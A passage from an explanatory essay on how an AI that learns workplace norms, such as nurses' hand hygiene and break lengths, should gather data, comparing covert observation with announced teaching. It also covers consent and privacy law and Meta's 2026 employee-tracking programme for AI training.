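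Alliances are easier when the AI learns several norms at once. Suppose three nurses each want a different exception to the ward's rules. Each values her own exception at 3 and each of the others' at −1. If they vote honestly on each exception, all three fail by two votes to one. But if two nurses agree to vote for each other's exceptions, both pass. Those two nurses each gain 2 and the third loses 2, although no nurse could have gained by voting dishonestly on her own.

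A strategyproof rule also works as intended only if people believe that honesty is in their interest. The listeners in Cen and colleagues' music experiment changed their behaviour according to what they thought the algorithm counted. If the five nurses wrongly think that the AI takes the average, and all exaggerate as they did in the last section, the median break is about 37 minutes, only three minutes below the honest result. This misunderstanding does little harm here, but it would do more if the nurse in the middle misjudged the rule most.

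The simple median is at least easy to explain. The AI picks the limit with as many nurses above it as below it, so a nurse who already wants more than that gains nothing by taking a longer break. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method is much harder to explain, and a labeller who doesn't understand it has to trust that it removes the reason to steer.

None of these rules removes the wish to look good. If every nurse cuts her break by ten minutes because managers may see the recordings, both the median and the average fall from 40 to 30 minutes. The nurses aren't trying to change the limit, so they would shorten their breaks under any rule for combining the break lengths.

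## Does covert observation or announced teaching give the more accurate norm?

Nurses who didn't know about the AI would have no reason to shorten their breaks to look good on its recordings. In *covert observation*, the AI learns from people who don't know about it. In *announced teaching*, the hospital tells staff about the AI and may ask them to teach it.

Which method is more accurate depends on what the AI is trying to find out. Covert observation is better for predicting how much hand gel the ward will use next month, because the AI needs to know what staff do when they aren't thinking about an AI. The choice is harder if it has to advise a new nurse on what her colleagues expect of her, because people disagree about which behaviour reveals a norm.

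### Which behaviour reveals the norm?

One view is that people show what they really value only when nobody is watching. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder the king and take his kingdom. Glaucon argues that just and unjust people would behave alike with such a ring. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) retell the story in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, and their experiments support a milder version of Glaucon's argument.

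The researchers used the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides \$10 with an anonymous receiver who has no say. Forty students decided how much to give. Before the receivers had heard about the game, the researchers offered each dictator \$9 to leave it. If a dictator accepted, the receiver would get nothing and never know there had been money to share.

Eleven of the 40 dictators accepted the offer to leave, including 9 of the 27 who had decided to give. Neither caring only about the money nor wanting the receiver to have something explains this choice, since a dictator could stay and keep all \$10, or stay, keep \$9 and give away \$1.

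A second study tested whether they left because of what the receiver would know. Of 45 new dictators, 21 played the same game and nine of them left. The other 24 played a private version, in which the receiver would never hear about the game and any gift would look like extra payment for an earlier task. Only one of them left. If dictators had left only to escape a hard decision, or because the researchers seemed to want them to take the \$9, they should have left the private game just as often. In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox similarly found that more people betrayed their partner in a game about trust when the partner couldn't tell.

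Dana and colleagues conclude that people often give because they don't want to violate others' expectations, and not because they care about the receiver's welfare. A learner that took every gift in the ordinary game as concern for strangers would overestimate that concern. But generosity didn't disappear in private. Dictators in the private game still planned to give \$1.79 on average, compared with \$2.67 in the ordinary game, and the difference could easily be due to chance. (The researchers could still see what they gave, so even these dictators had an audience of sorts.)

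Receivers did better in the private game. Once nine dictators had left the ordinary game, the average gift there works out at \$1.33. People gave less on average when they could pay to avoid an audience than when they had none. Something similar could happen on a ward if a nurse who would have followed the norm in front of an AI swaps shifts to avoid it. The experiments also suggest that deleting names from the AI's records won't make people behave as if nobody were watching. Receivers never knew who their dictator was, but a third of the dictators in the ordinary game still gave up money to keep receivers from knowing they had one.

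### The case for watched behaviour

Someone who cleans her hands in front of a colleague but skips it when alone may still think the rule is right and break it when she is tired. If so, watched behaviour is the better guide to the norm, because it shows what people are prepared to defend.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, give some support to this view, although they write about consumers. They distinguish *revealed preferences*, which fit what a person does, from *normative preferences*, which represent her true interests. The two are more likely to differ when she accepts a default without really choosing, when the decision is complicated or unfamiliar, when marketing has influenced her, or when the costs and benefits come at different times.

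The last condition is common on a ward, because cleaning hands takes time now and prevents an infection that would appear days later. In a numerical example from Beshears and colleagues, an action has an immediate downside of 4 and a later benefit of 6, and a person counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value. If the action is cleaning her hands, then when she thinks about tomorrow's shift it is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so she intends to do it. When the moment comes, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she doesn't. A covert observer sees her lapse but not her intention, even if she renews it every evening.

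Covert observation removes the audience's influence on a choice, but not the other influences. In lecture slides on retirement saving, Laibson (2010) gives the share of employees at a typical American firm who join its savings plan within a year: 40% if they have to sign up themselves, 50% if they only need to tick a box, 70% if they have to say yes or no, and 90% if the firm enrols everyone who doesn't object. He asks which of these is the normative preference. A covert observer on a hospital ward would face the same difficulty, because hand-hygiene compliance might depend heavily on where the hospital puts the gel.

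This argument shows that unwatched behaviour can misrepresent what people value, but not that watched behaviour represents it any better. A nurse may perform a ritual in front of her colleagues even though she would happily abolish it. Beshears and colleagues also use "normative" in a special sense, to mean what is good for the person choosing rather than what people approve of in one another.

### The case for asking about expectations

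A third view is that neither kind of behaviour reveals the norm, because a norm consists partly of what people expect from one another. Dana and colleagues suggest a simple model of the dictator game that shows how much this can matter. With the letters changed, a dictator's satisfaction is

$$U = 10 - g - s\,|e - g|$$

where $g$ is her gift, $e$ is what she thinks the receiver expects, and $s$ is how much she minds departing from that. If she thinks the receiver expects \$5 and $s$ is above 1, she gives \$5. If she thinks the receiver expects nothing, she gives nothing. Her values are the same in both cases. The model also explains why someone would pay to leave. Whenever $s$ is above 0.2, giving up \$1 to bring $e$ down to zero is worth it. (It doesn't explain the gifts in the private game, where $e$ was already zero.)

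Some dictators said in interviews afterwards that keeping all \$10 was what one ought to do and what others expected. A learner that saw only their choices couldn't distinguish them from people who believed in sharing and were too selfish to do it. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what they think the norm is. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* measures norms in sharing games this way, by asking what is appropriate instead of watching people play.

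People's reactions to one another can still provide evidence of what they expect, as when one customer tells another to return a tray. Without such reactions, a shared habit can look like a rule. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether AI models can work out norms in simulated settings with other agents. It retested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms the model had already learned perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as using the same exit or pausing after each step. The model did as well as before on most of the norms but worse on two that forbade using a particular door. In one of these, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

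The third view is the most convincing for the injunctive norm, because that norm is by definition about what people approve of and expect. But an AI can't observe expectations directly, so its designers still have to decide what evidence of them to collect.

### Why a planner might choose partial privacy

In *Image versus Information*, Ali and Bénabou (2020) analyse a planner, such as a government, who wants people to behave well and also wants to learn what they value in order to set good policy. Making behaviour more visible encourages people to behave well, but makes it harder for the planner to learn what they value.

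The planner first decides how visible each person's behaviour will be to other people. Everyone then chooses how much to contribute to some good cause. The planner sees the average contribution, draws a conclusion about what people value, and sets her policy. When people differ in their values, the average contribution is

$$\bar a = \bar v + \theta + x\,\xi\,\mu$$

The planner knows $\bar v$, how public-spirited people are on average, and wants to find out $\theta$, how much they value this particular cause. The last term is the effect of having an audience. As in Bénabou and Tirole's earlier model, $x$ is visibility and $\mu$ is image concern, here averaged over the population. The new symbol, $\xi$, is how much a slightly larger contribution improves a person's reputation.

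The planner doesn't know $\mu$, but she has a best guess, $\bar\mu$. If she uses it to subtract the effect of the audience, her estimate of $\theta$ is

$$\hat\theta = \bar a - \bar v - x\,\xi\,\bar\mu = \theta + x\,\xi\,(\mu - \bar\mu)$$

Her error is therefore proportional to visibility. Suppose that $x\xi = 1$, and that she expects $\mu$ to be 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average contribution is 3 after she subtracts $\bar v$, she estimates that $\theta$ is 2. If people are more anxious about their image than she thinks, and $\mu$ is 1.5, then $\theta$ is only 1.5. If her prior for $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 1, she should give this estimate a weight of 80% and her prior 20%. If she doubles visibility, she should give the two equal weight. With no visibility, she could rely entirely on people's behaviour.

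A larger population doesn't solve this. Individual differences in image concern cancel out in the average, but a mistake about the average itself doesn't.

How much visibility the planner should choose depends on what she knows about $\mu$:

1. If she knows it in advance, she can subtract the effect of the audience exactly. She learns $\theta$ perfectly however visible people are, so she can set visibility at whatever level produces the behaviour she wants.
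2. If she finds it out only after setting visibility, she still learns $\theta$. But contributions now rise and fall with people's image concern, for reasons unrelated to the value of the cause, and this is wasteful. With the numbers above, she should choose a fifth less visibility than in the first case.
3. If she never finds it out, visibility also spoils what she learns, so she should choose less than in the second case, though still more than none.

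Some visibility is still worthwhile in the third case. A small amount improves behaviour immediately and barely harms her estimate, because the variance of her error grows with the square of visibility.

### What carries over to an AI

The planner in this model accepts some visibility because she benefits when people behave well. If she wanted only to learn, she would choose complete privacy. A hospital is in the planner's position, since patients are protected even when nurses clean their hands for show. A company that only wants training data does not benefit in this way, so Ali and Bénabou give it no reason to prefer partial visibility to covert observation.

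The first of the three cases is encouraging for announced methods. If a hospital has measured how much being watched changes behaviour on its wards, it can tell everyone about the AI and correct for the effect. The correction works only while the effect stays the same, and the effect varies widely between professions and settings.

The model is about what people know of one another, and it doesn't count the planner as part of the audience. But an AI that records people may itself be an audience. The participants in Treiman and colleagues' experiments gave up money when they thought an AI was learning from them, although nobody they knew would see their choices. Letting an AI record everything on a hospital ward may therefore change how staff behave, even if colleagues and managers see only averages.

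Each person in the model is also too small to affect the policy, so nobody has a reason to steer or to teach. That assumption is reasonable for a whole country, but not for five nurses whose own breaks determine the limit on their breaks. Ali and Bénabou point out that people who want to influence policy have a reason to answer even opinion polls strategically. Because the model has no teaching, it omits the main advantage of telling people about the learner.

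Finally, the model assumes that nearly everyone wants to look public-spirited and that contributing is the way to do it. People who misjudge what an AI values may shift their behaviour in another direction, like the job applicants who played up their analytical side.

### Comparing the two methods

The table compares covert observation with announced teaching for three kinds of demonstrator. It gives the better method for each target and the reason.

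| If told, the demonstrator would | To learn what people do | To learn what people approve of |
|---|---|---|
| Try to help the AI learn | Covert. Lessons favour clear cases and leave out lapses, so they aren't a fair sample of ordinary work. | Announced. She can explain reasons and exceptions that her ordinary work doesn't reveal, though the AI must allow for exaggeration. |
| Try to look good | Covert. An audience makes her follow the rule more often than usual. | Announced, for finding out what the rule is. She moves towards what she thinks others approve of, but this doesn't show how much she cares about it. |
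| Try to steer the AI | Covert. She has no reason to distort her behaviour if she doesn't know that it will set a rule. | Covert, unless the learning rule removes her reason to steer. Her ordinary work is weak evidence of approval, but her lessons could be deliberately misleading. |

In every row of the table, covert observation is better for learning what people do. But it doesn't show the AI how people act without an audience, because nurses who don't know about the AI still know that their colleagues and patients can see them.

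It is harder for an AI to learn what people approve of by covert observation because the data include unmarked violations. Suppose that one occasion in 500 is an emergency in which everyone would approve of a nurse skipping the hand gel. In 1,000 occasions, the AI sees two emergencies, and she skips the gel both times. She also skips it on about half of the other 998 occasions, when her colleagues would disapprove. Even if emergencies made no difference, there would be about a one-in-four chance of her skipping it in both.

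More covert data would show that nurses skip the gel more often in emergencies, but not that their colleagues excuse it. The AI would need to see how colleagues react to learn that. The best argument for learning covertly what people approve of is that they may complain about one another more freely when they don't know they are being recorded. But many violations pass without comment, either because nobody minds or because nobody wants an argument.

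Both methods can fail together. Suppose every nurse on a ward thinks a handover ritual is pointless but believes the others insist on it. An AI observing covertly would see them all perform it for one another. If the hospital asked them to teach the AI the ward's norms, they would all teach the ritual. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, and Ali and Bénabou say a richer version of their model should include it. To discover it, the AI would have to ask each nurse privately what she thinks of the ritual and what she believes her colleagues think.

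### Combining covert records with teaching

Each method is better at a different task, so a hospital could use covert observation to learn how often staff do things, and announced teaching to learn why they do them and when they make exceptions. The covert observation would have to come first, because staff would know about the AI once they had taught it.

Covert observation and announced teaching will often give different norms. Nurses who clean their hands half the time may teach the AI that they should always do so. An AI that averaged the two would conclude that the norm is to clean hands three times in four, which is neither what nurses do nor what they approve of. It should record what nurses do separately from what they approve of.

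Beshears and colleagues think that when evidence conflicts in this way, people's statements about their own preferences deserve some weight. People sometimes make such statements to impress others, they argue, but people also act to impress others. They would also give more weight to people who have experience and no conflict of interest. They cite a finding that people with new credit cards pay four times as much in fees as experienced cardholders, which suggests that early choices contain many mistakes. A hospital could therefore leave nurses in their first weeks out of the covert record. It could also invite experienced nurses from another hospital to help teach the AI, since they wouldn't have to live under its rules, although they would know less about local customs.

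Beshears and colleagues want governments to give advice only when several ways of measuring preferences agree, and to leave people free to ignore it. An AI could follow the same policy. If staff usually do something, teach it, and say privately that they approve of it, the AI can be fairly confident that it is a norm. If these sources conflict, it would do better to ask than to enforce its best guess.

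### Telling some people and not others

A hospital could also tell staff on randomly chosen wards about the AI and compare them with staff on the other wards. It would have to choose whole wards rather than individuals, because nurses talk to one another, and check that staff on the chosen wards had read the notice. The second dictator experiment is a good model, because its two groups faced the same decision and differed only in what the receiver would know.

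The difference between the wards' averages could still be misleading. Suppose nurses clean their hands 50% of the time when they don't know about the AI. If half of those who are told want to look good, with $m = 1$, and half want a more lenient rule, with $m = -1$, the first group's rate rises to 73% and the second group's falls to 27%. The average stays at 50%, so the hospital would conclude that its notice had no effect when it had changed everyone's behaviour. To avoid this mistake, the hospital should also compare how much nurses differ from one another on each ward.

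### Announcing the AI but not the date

Giving everyone notice long before recording starts lets the novelty wear off. This may help with self-conscious people, but not with people who want to steer what the AI learns. If they know the start date, they can wait until then to change their behaviour.

It would be better to announce the AI but keep the date secret. Suppose the hospital says the AI will learn from one of the next ten weeks, without saying which. The nurse who wanted a 60-minute limit on breaks now has to exaggerate for ten weeks to influence one week of data, which has the same effect as raising $k$, her dislike of taking the wrong break, from 0.1 to 1. If nobody else tries to steer the AI and it takes the average, the limit falls from 45.7 minutes to 40.8, close to the 40 that honest breaks would produce.

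The uncertainty should also weaken the wish to look good, because each action has only a one-in-ten chance of reaching the AI. Ali and Bénabou count this chance as one of the things that determine visibility, so the design is a form of partial privacy. A nurse might clean her hands 50% of the time when unobserved and 80% when certain she is observed. Under this design, she would clean them 53% of the time if the effect of being watched is proportional to the chance, and about 59% if it grows with the square root of the chance. Nobody has tested either the design or these predictions on an AI that learns norms.

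An unannounced observation date makes it harder for nurses to teach by example, because they don't know which week to demonstrate the rare cases. The hospital could collect those demonstrations in separate teaching sessions.

### How long can covertness last?

Acting on a covert record may reveal that it exists. Suppose the official limit on breaks is 30 minutes but staff usually take 43, and a new AI starts planning shifts around 43-minute breaks. The staff would probably realise that their breaks had been recorded.

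After staff discovered the covert observation, any new data would come from people who knew they were being watched. If they then cleaned their hands more often, an AI retrained on that data without correcting for the effect of being watched would infer that staff had started to care much more about hygiene in the year the AI arrived.

People can also respond by leaving. The photographers in Peukert and colleagues' study cut their uploads further after image generators became widely known, so people may react more strongly to seeing what AI systems can do with their data than to first learning that it is being used.

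Discovery of covert recording could also spoil the data from wards that have no AI. In Ali and Bénabou's model, a person's concern for her image depends on whether she thinks others might see her, even if she is wrong. If staff learn that a hospital secretly recorded one ward, staff on every ward may suspect that they are being recorded too. The hospital would then have no baseline for how staff behave when they think nobody is watching.

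This matters because norms change. Ali and Bénabou's planner has to keep learning from behaviour for that reason, and their example is unmarried couples living together, which went from scandalous to ordinary. A covert record made before anyone suspected they were being watched could be accurate at first and slowly go out of date, and the hospital couldn't repeat the covert observation to find out. For hand hygiene, it could at least check how much gel it buys, but few norms leave similar evidence.

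## May people be observed for AI training without being told?

Covert observation usually gives an AI a better record of what people do, at least until they find out. This gives a hospital a motive to keep the AI secret from its nurses, but it doesn't settle whether the secrecy is permissible.

### Consent, privacy and unwitting teachers

The simplest objection is that the nurse never agreed. She took a job looking after patients, and the hospital is also using her work to train an AI. She might well have said yes, as most participants in the 2026 consent experiments did. But because nobody asked her, she had no chance to refuse or set conditions.

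Privacy is a separate objection, because it applies even when people know they are being recorded. A ward camera used to teach an AI how long breaks last also records which nurse cries in the corridor and which one has started going to the toilet more often.

A third objection is that the nurse becomes a teacher without knowing it, because the AI turns what she did into a rule for other people. This objection holds even if the hospital deletes every name and nothing leaks. If she skipped the hand gel because the ward was two nurses short, she might not want anyone to learn from that shift. If she had known about the AI, she could have explained this, or declined to help build a system that might take over part of her job.

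People often teach without knowing it. A new nurse picks up her colleagues' habits by watching them and rarely asks permission. But her colleagues can see her and correct her if she draws the wrong lesson, and she will work under the same rules as they do. An AI, by contrast, might learn a habit from one tired nurse and apply it on hundreds of wards.

The main argument for covert observation is that other people can be worse off without it. Only hidden observation revealed that Toronto's physicians cleaned their hands more reliably than its nurses. A hospital that trusted its open audits could have focused on the wrong group while patients caught infections from unwashed hands, a risk they hadn't consented to.

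Another argument is that people already accept being watched in public. Nobody needs permission to notice that drivers in a city run yellow lights, so a camera that counts them may seem no worse. But this argument doesn't cover places that aren't public, such as hospital wards. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum also argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that what people may reasonably expect depends on the setting. Someone on a park bench expects passers-by to see her, but not to keep a searchable record of everyone she has sat with.

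The argument from public benefit is much stronger for some projects than for others. It can support secretly counting how often people clean their hands if the count would prevent infections, but it does little to support secretly observing people so that a company's software gets better at using menus.

### What research codes allow

The *Belmont Report*, which a US national commission published in 1979, still underlies American research ethics. It treats informed consent as part of respecting people, but accepts that telling participants everything would sometimes ruin a study. Under the report, researchers may withhold information only if this is truly necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate by explaining the study to them afterwards.

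Researchers must also answer direct questions about the research truthfully. If a nurse asks a hidden observer whether he is studying her, he can't give her a cover story. The commission distinguished studies that disclosure would invalidate from those where it would only inconvenience the researchers. A hospital that could get the same information from sensors its staff know about, for example, would struggle to show that it needs hidden observers.

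The American Psychological Association's ethics code is more specific. Psychologists may observe people in their ordinary surroundings without consent if they don't expect to cause distress or harm, they protect confidentiality, and disclosing what they saw wouldn't expose anyone to legal liability or damage their finances, employability or reputation. A similar exception covers research on how well organisations work, if it poses no risk to anyone's employability.

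The rule is stricter for recordings. Psychologists need consent before they record voices or images, with two exceptions. They may record people in public places if they are only observing and don't expect the recording to identify or harm anyone. In a study that involves deception, they may wait until the debriefing to ask for consent to use the recording.

Under these conditions, there is a fair case for letting two students observe covertly if they note only whether a person is a nurse or a physician and whether she cleaned her hands. Using a hidden camera that keeps faces is hard to justify, because somebody could lose her job over the footage.

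The code requires more if researchers actively mislead people. The study must have significant value, and there must be no feasible way to do it honestly. The researchers must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

Most companies that train AI do not have to follow any of this. The association's code applies to its members, and the US federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, apply mainly to research that the government conducts or funds.

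In a well-known example from 2014, Facebook published an experiment in which it had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between them. Two of the authors had links to Cornell University, but Cornell's ethics board decided that the experiment fell outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The journal's editor later expressed concern that the users might not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

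### Europe: a reason, and notice at the time

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both companies and universities. An organisation that uses data about identifiable people must tell them what it is doing and why. It also needs a lawful basis, such as their consent or a *legitimate interest* of its own that their interests and rights don't override.

When an organisation collects data directly from people, Article 13 requires it to inform them at the time. The EU regulators' guidelines on transparency count observation by cameras and other sensors as direct collection, so debriefing the nurses a month later would usually be too late.

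Consent rarely gives an employer a lawful basis. It is valid only if people give it freely, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, thinks this is unlikely at work because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. The Board's 2020 guidelines on consent describe an exception, in which a film crew wants to film in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there for consent, and anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere and is not penalised.

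A private hospital would more likely rely on legitimate interest. It would have to show that it needed the data, that a less intrusive method wouldn't do, and that the nurses' interests didn't outweigh its own. In a 2024 opinion, the Board accepted that an organisation can develop an AI model on this basis. But the weighing of interests depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, and nurses can hardly expect an AI that the hospital has hidden from them.

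European law sometimes permits hidden cameras at work. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights, applying the European Convention on Human Rights rather than EU law, accepted covert filming of supermarket cashiers. The manager had good reason to suspect serious theft, and the filming lasted ten days. The Court said that the slightest suspicion would not have been enough. An employer who only wants natural training data has no such suspicion, so the case does little to justify recording workers covertly.

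The GDPR doesn't cover data that nobody can trace to a person. A tally kept by a student observing in secret may therefore be lawful where a hidden camera isn't. But on a small ward, even a tally by profession and shift might identify one nurse.

### America: mostly notice

US employers have far more freedom. In Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Yale law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa said that federal law sets no limit on worker surveillance, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it in broad terms. In the same article, Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto said that European law would probably prohibit logging employees' keystrokes for AI training. He said German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

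Ajunwa's summary is slightly too strong. Federal wiretapping law restricts intercepting communications, but it allows interception with consent, which employers can get when they hire someone. California also requires more than notice. Since 2023, its Consumer Privacy Act has given employees of large companies the right to ask what data their employer holds on them and to have it deleted, with many exceptions.

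New York, which is more typical, requires employers who monitor email or internet use to give new employees written notice and have them acknowledge it. The law gives employees no right to refuse the monitoring.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta told staff about its Model Capability Initiative (MCI) but gave them no choice about taking part. Software on its US employees' work computers would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional snapshots of their screens. Meta wanted to train *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and its models still had trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. According to Reuters, employees were told in an internal memo that they could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesperson promised that Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance.

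When employees asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that they couldn't on a company laptop. According to Mint's *‘Eye of Sauron’, ‘super uncomfortable’*, the most popular response was "This makes me super uncomfortable", and staff nicknamed the recording icon the "Eye of Sauron". Meta was about to lay off a tenth of its workforce, and some employees feared they were training their replacements.

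MCI recorded more than the first announcement suggested. Reuters' *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course*, published in late May, described internal documents showing that MCI drew on more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and chat messages that colleagues abroad sent to US staff. Meta said it had notified those colleagues and was interested in how people use computers, not in what was on their screens.

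This raised a problem under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, which restricts using data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. Kleanthi Sardeli of noyb, an Austrian privacy group, told Reuters that feeding an employee's chats into an AI model was incompatible with the reason for collecting them. Meta told the Irish data protection regulator that EU employees' data didn't fall within the tool's "primary purpose". By 1 June the regulator had not opened a formal investigation, according to The Next Web's *Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026).

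Under the GDPR, whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one depends partly on the link between them, the setting, and the possible consequences for the people involved. A message to a colleague in California has little to do with training an agent that might one day do the sender's job. Sardeli's argument therefore looks strong, but it is an advocate's argument rather than a ruling.

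More than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against MCI by June, when Meta made two concessions. According to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*, employees could pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time and apply for a full exemption, though Meta's memo didn't explain who would qualify. Opponents called the concessions inadequate and demanded that Meta scrap the programme.

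Bosworth had assured staff that the data was "tightly controlled", but an engineer then discovered that people across the company could open it, including private conversations. On 22 June, Meta announced it was halting MCI while it investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026).

The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended the programme but not cancelled it, and that employees would have a choice if it came back.

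Mion (2026) reports in *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* that Meta also faces a lawsuit from 26 employees, who allege that it used AI and keystroke monitoring to target people on medical or parental leave for layoffs. This is only an allegation, and the monitoring may be unrelated to MCI. But the lawsuit helps explain why a promise to use data for only one purpose may not reassure people whose employer can dismiss them.

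### What an announced, compulsory scheme records

If everyone has to take part, people who dislike the AI stay in the data, which avoids the statistical distortion that opting out can cause. But the data then also includes people who know they are being recorded, don't want to be, and may have a reason to spoil what the AI learns.

How much this matters depends on what the AI is learning. Someone who uses dropdown menus hundreds of times a day is unlikely to keep up an unusual way of using them, and has little to gain from trying. She can more easily change what she writes in messages. If an AI tried to learn from those messages how bluntly colleagues may criticise one another, it might infer that the company is politer than it is, because she had moved her blunt conversations to her own phone.

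Meta's pause button could have a similar effect without anyone changing what they write. Suppose that 30 of an employee's 100 messages are blunt, and she pauses the recording for half of the blunt ones and a tenth of the rest. The AI then learns from 15 blunt messages and 63 polite ones, and infers that 19% are blunt instead of 30%. A compulsory scheme with a pause button can therefore have gaps like those of a voluntary one, but they fall within each person's record, where they are harder to notice.

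Nobody appears to have published data on whether Meta's employees worked differently under MCI. The company's statements don't make clear what it did with the data it collected. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, which summarises reporting by Business Insider, a manager said in July that Meta hadn't used the data to train its latest models. Bosworth said the same month that the data had been more useful than expected. Data that helps teach an agent to click through menus can still misrepresent how people treat each other.

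Measuring whether employees changed their behaviour would require records from before the announcement, and Meta may have them. An employee who analysed MCI's log files concluded that Meta had added the tool to its existing security software, which gave the tool access to details such as the web addresses people visited and the changes they made to code. Meta called her post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate". If she was right about the software, Meta could compare the weeks before and after the April announcement. But that would mean using security records for research, another change of purpose that employees might resent.

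### Notice without a date

Keeping the recording dates secret makes it harder for staff to steer what the AI learns, and it is also an ethical compromise. If the hospital tells staff what the AI is for, what it will record and who will see the results, they know they are teaching it, although they have no choice about taking part.

New York's notice law lets employers monitor staff without telling them exactly when, since the required notice says monitoring may happen "at any and all times". The GDPR requires more detail, including the purposes, the recipients and how long the organisation will keep the data. It doesn't explicitly require the exact hour of recording, so a hospital with a lawful basis could probably withhold that.

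The notice has to be specific about the purpose. According to Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training*, Meta's employees agreed to monitoring of their work devices when they joined. Few of them can have taken this as permission to train agents on their keystrokes. If Meta had relied on that agreement and said nothing in April, the recording would effectively have been covert.

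### Agreeing in advance to a surprise

Advance consent lets people choose whether to be observed. The hospital could ask nurses to agree to ten days of recording in the next six months, without saying which days. The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller have proposed something similar for studies that mislead participants. Under their *authorised deception*, researchers tell people beforehand that the description of the study won't be fully accurate, and ask whether they are willing to take part on those terms.

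A nurse who agreed in January to be observed on ten days, without being told which, may have stopped thinking about the AI by April. Her behaviour could then be close to what it would be if she didn't know about the observation. This is reasonable to hope for but has not been shown, and she might equally wonder every morning whether today is one of the ten days.

Nurses can consent freely only if refusing won't harm them. Managers shouldn't know who refused, and the hospital shouldn't pay so much that nurses feel they can't afford to refuse. Suppose 30 of 50 nurses agree. The other 20 may have different habits, but the hospital could get some idea of whether they do by comparing the 30 nurses' use of hand gel with the ward's total, which doesn't identify anyone.

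It would also have to avoid recording the 20 by accident. A ward camera films everyone who walks past, including patients and visitors, much as MCI captured messages from colleagues who didn't have the software. Badges that register only when a consenting nurse uses a dispenser would be better, though they would not record how others react to her.

### Withdrawing afterwards

A right to withdraw lets people refuse the use of a recording once they know what it contains. It can accompany notice or advance consent, and psychologists must offer it to participants they have deceived. If a hospital has covertly observed a nurse, withdrawing can't undo that, but it does let her stop the AI from learning from her any further.

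People can withdraw their data only if someone can find it. Meta told employees that it had separated MCI's data from information identifying them, and that it therefore couldn't look up or delete any one person's records. Removing names protects people from a curious manager but also prevents them from withdrawing. A hospital could give each nurse a random code as the only link to her records, and destroy the codes after a month. She could withdraw during that month, and afterwards it would be harder for anyone to trace the records to her.

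The AI should also wait until that month is over before it learns from the records. If it only averages the lengths of breaks, the hospital can remove one nurse's records and calculate the average again. But a large neural network doesn't store each person's contribution in a separate place, so the only sure way to remove one may be to retrain it from an earlier point. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, but this doesn't make the earlier use of their data unlawful.

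Nurses can also use withdrawal to steer the AI. Suppose it records breaks of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes and sets the limit at the average, 40. The nurse who took the 20-minute break was unusually busy that week and would like a limit of 60. If she withdraws, the limit rises to 45, which both corrects a misleading record and moves the rule in her favour. The hospital can weaken the motive to influence the rule by telling nurses straight away what it recorded about them, but announcing the limit only after the deadline for withdrawing.
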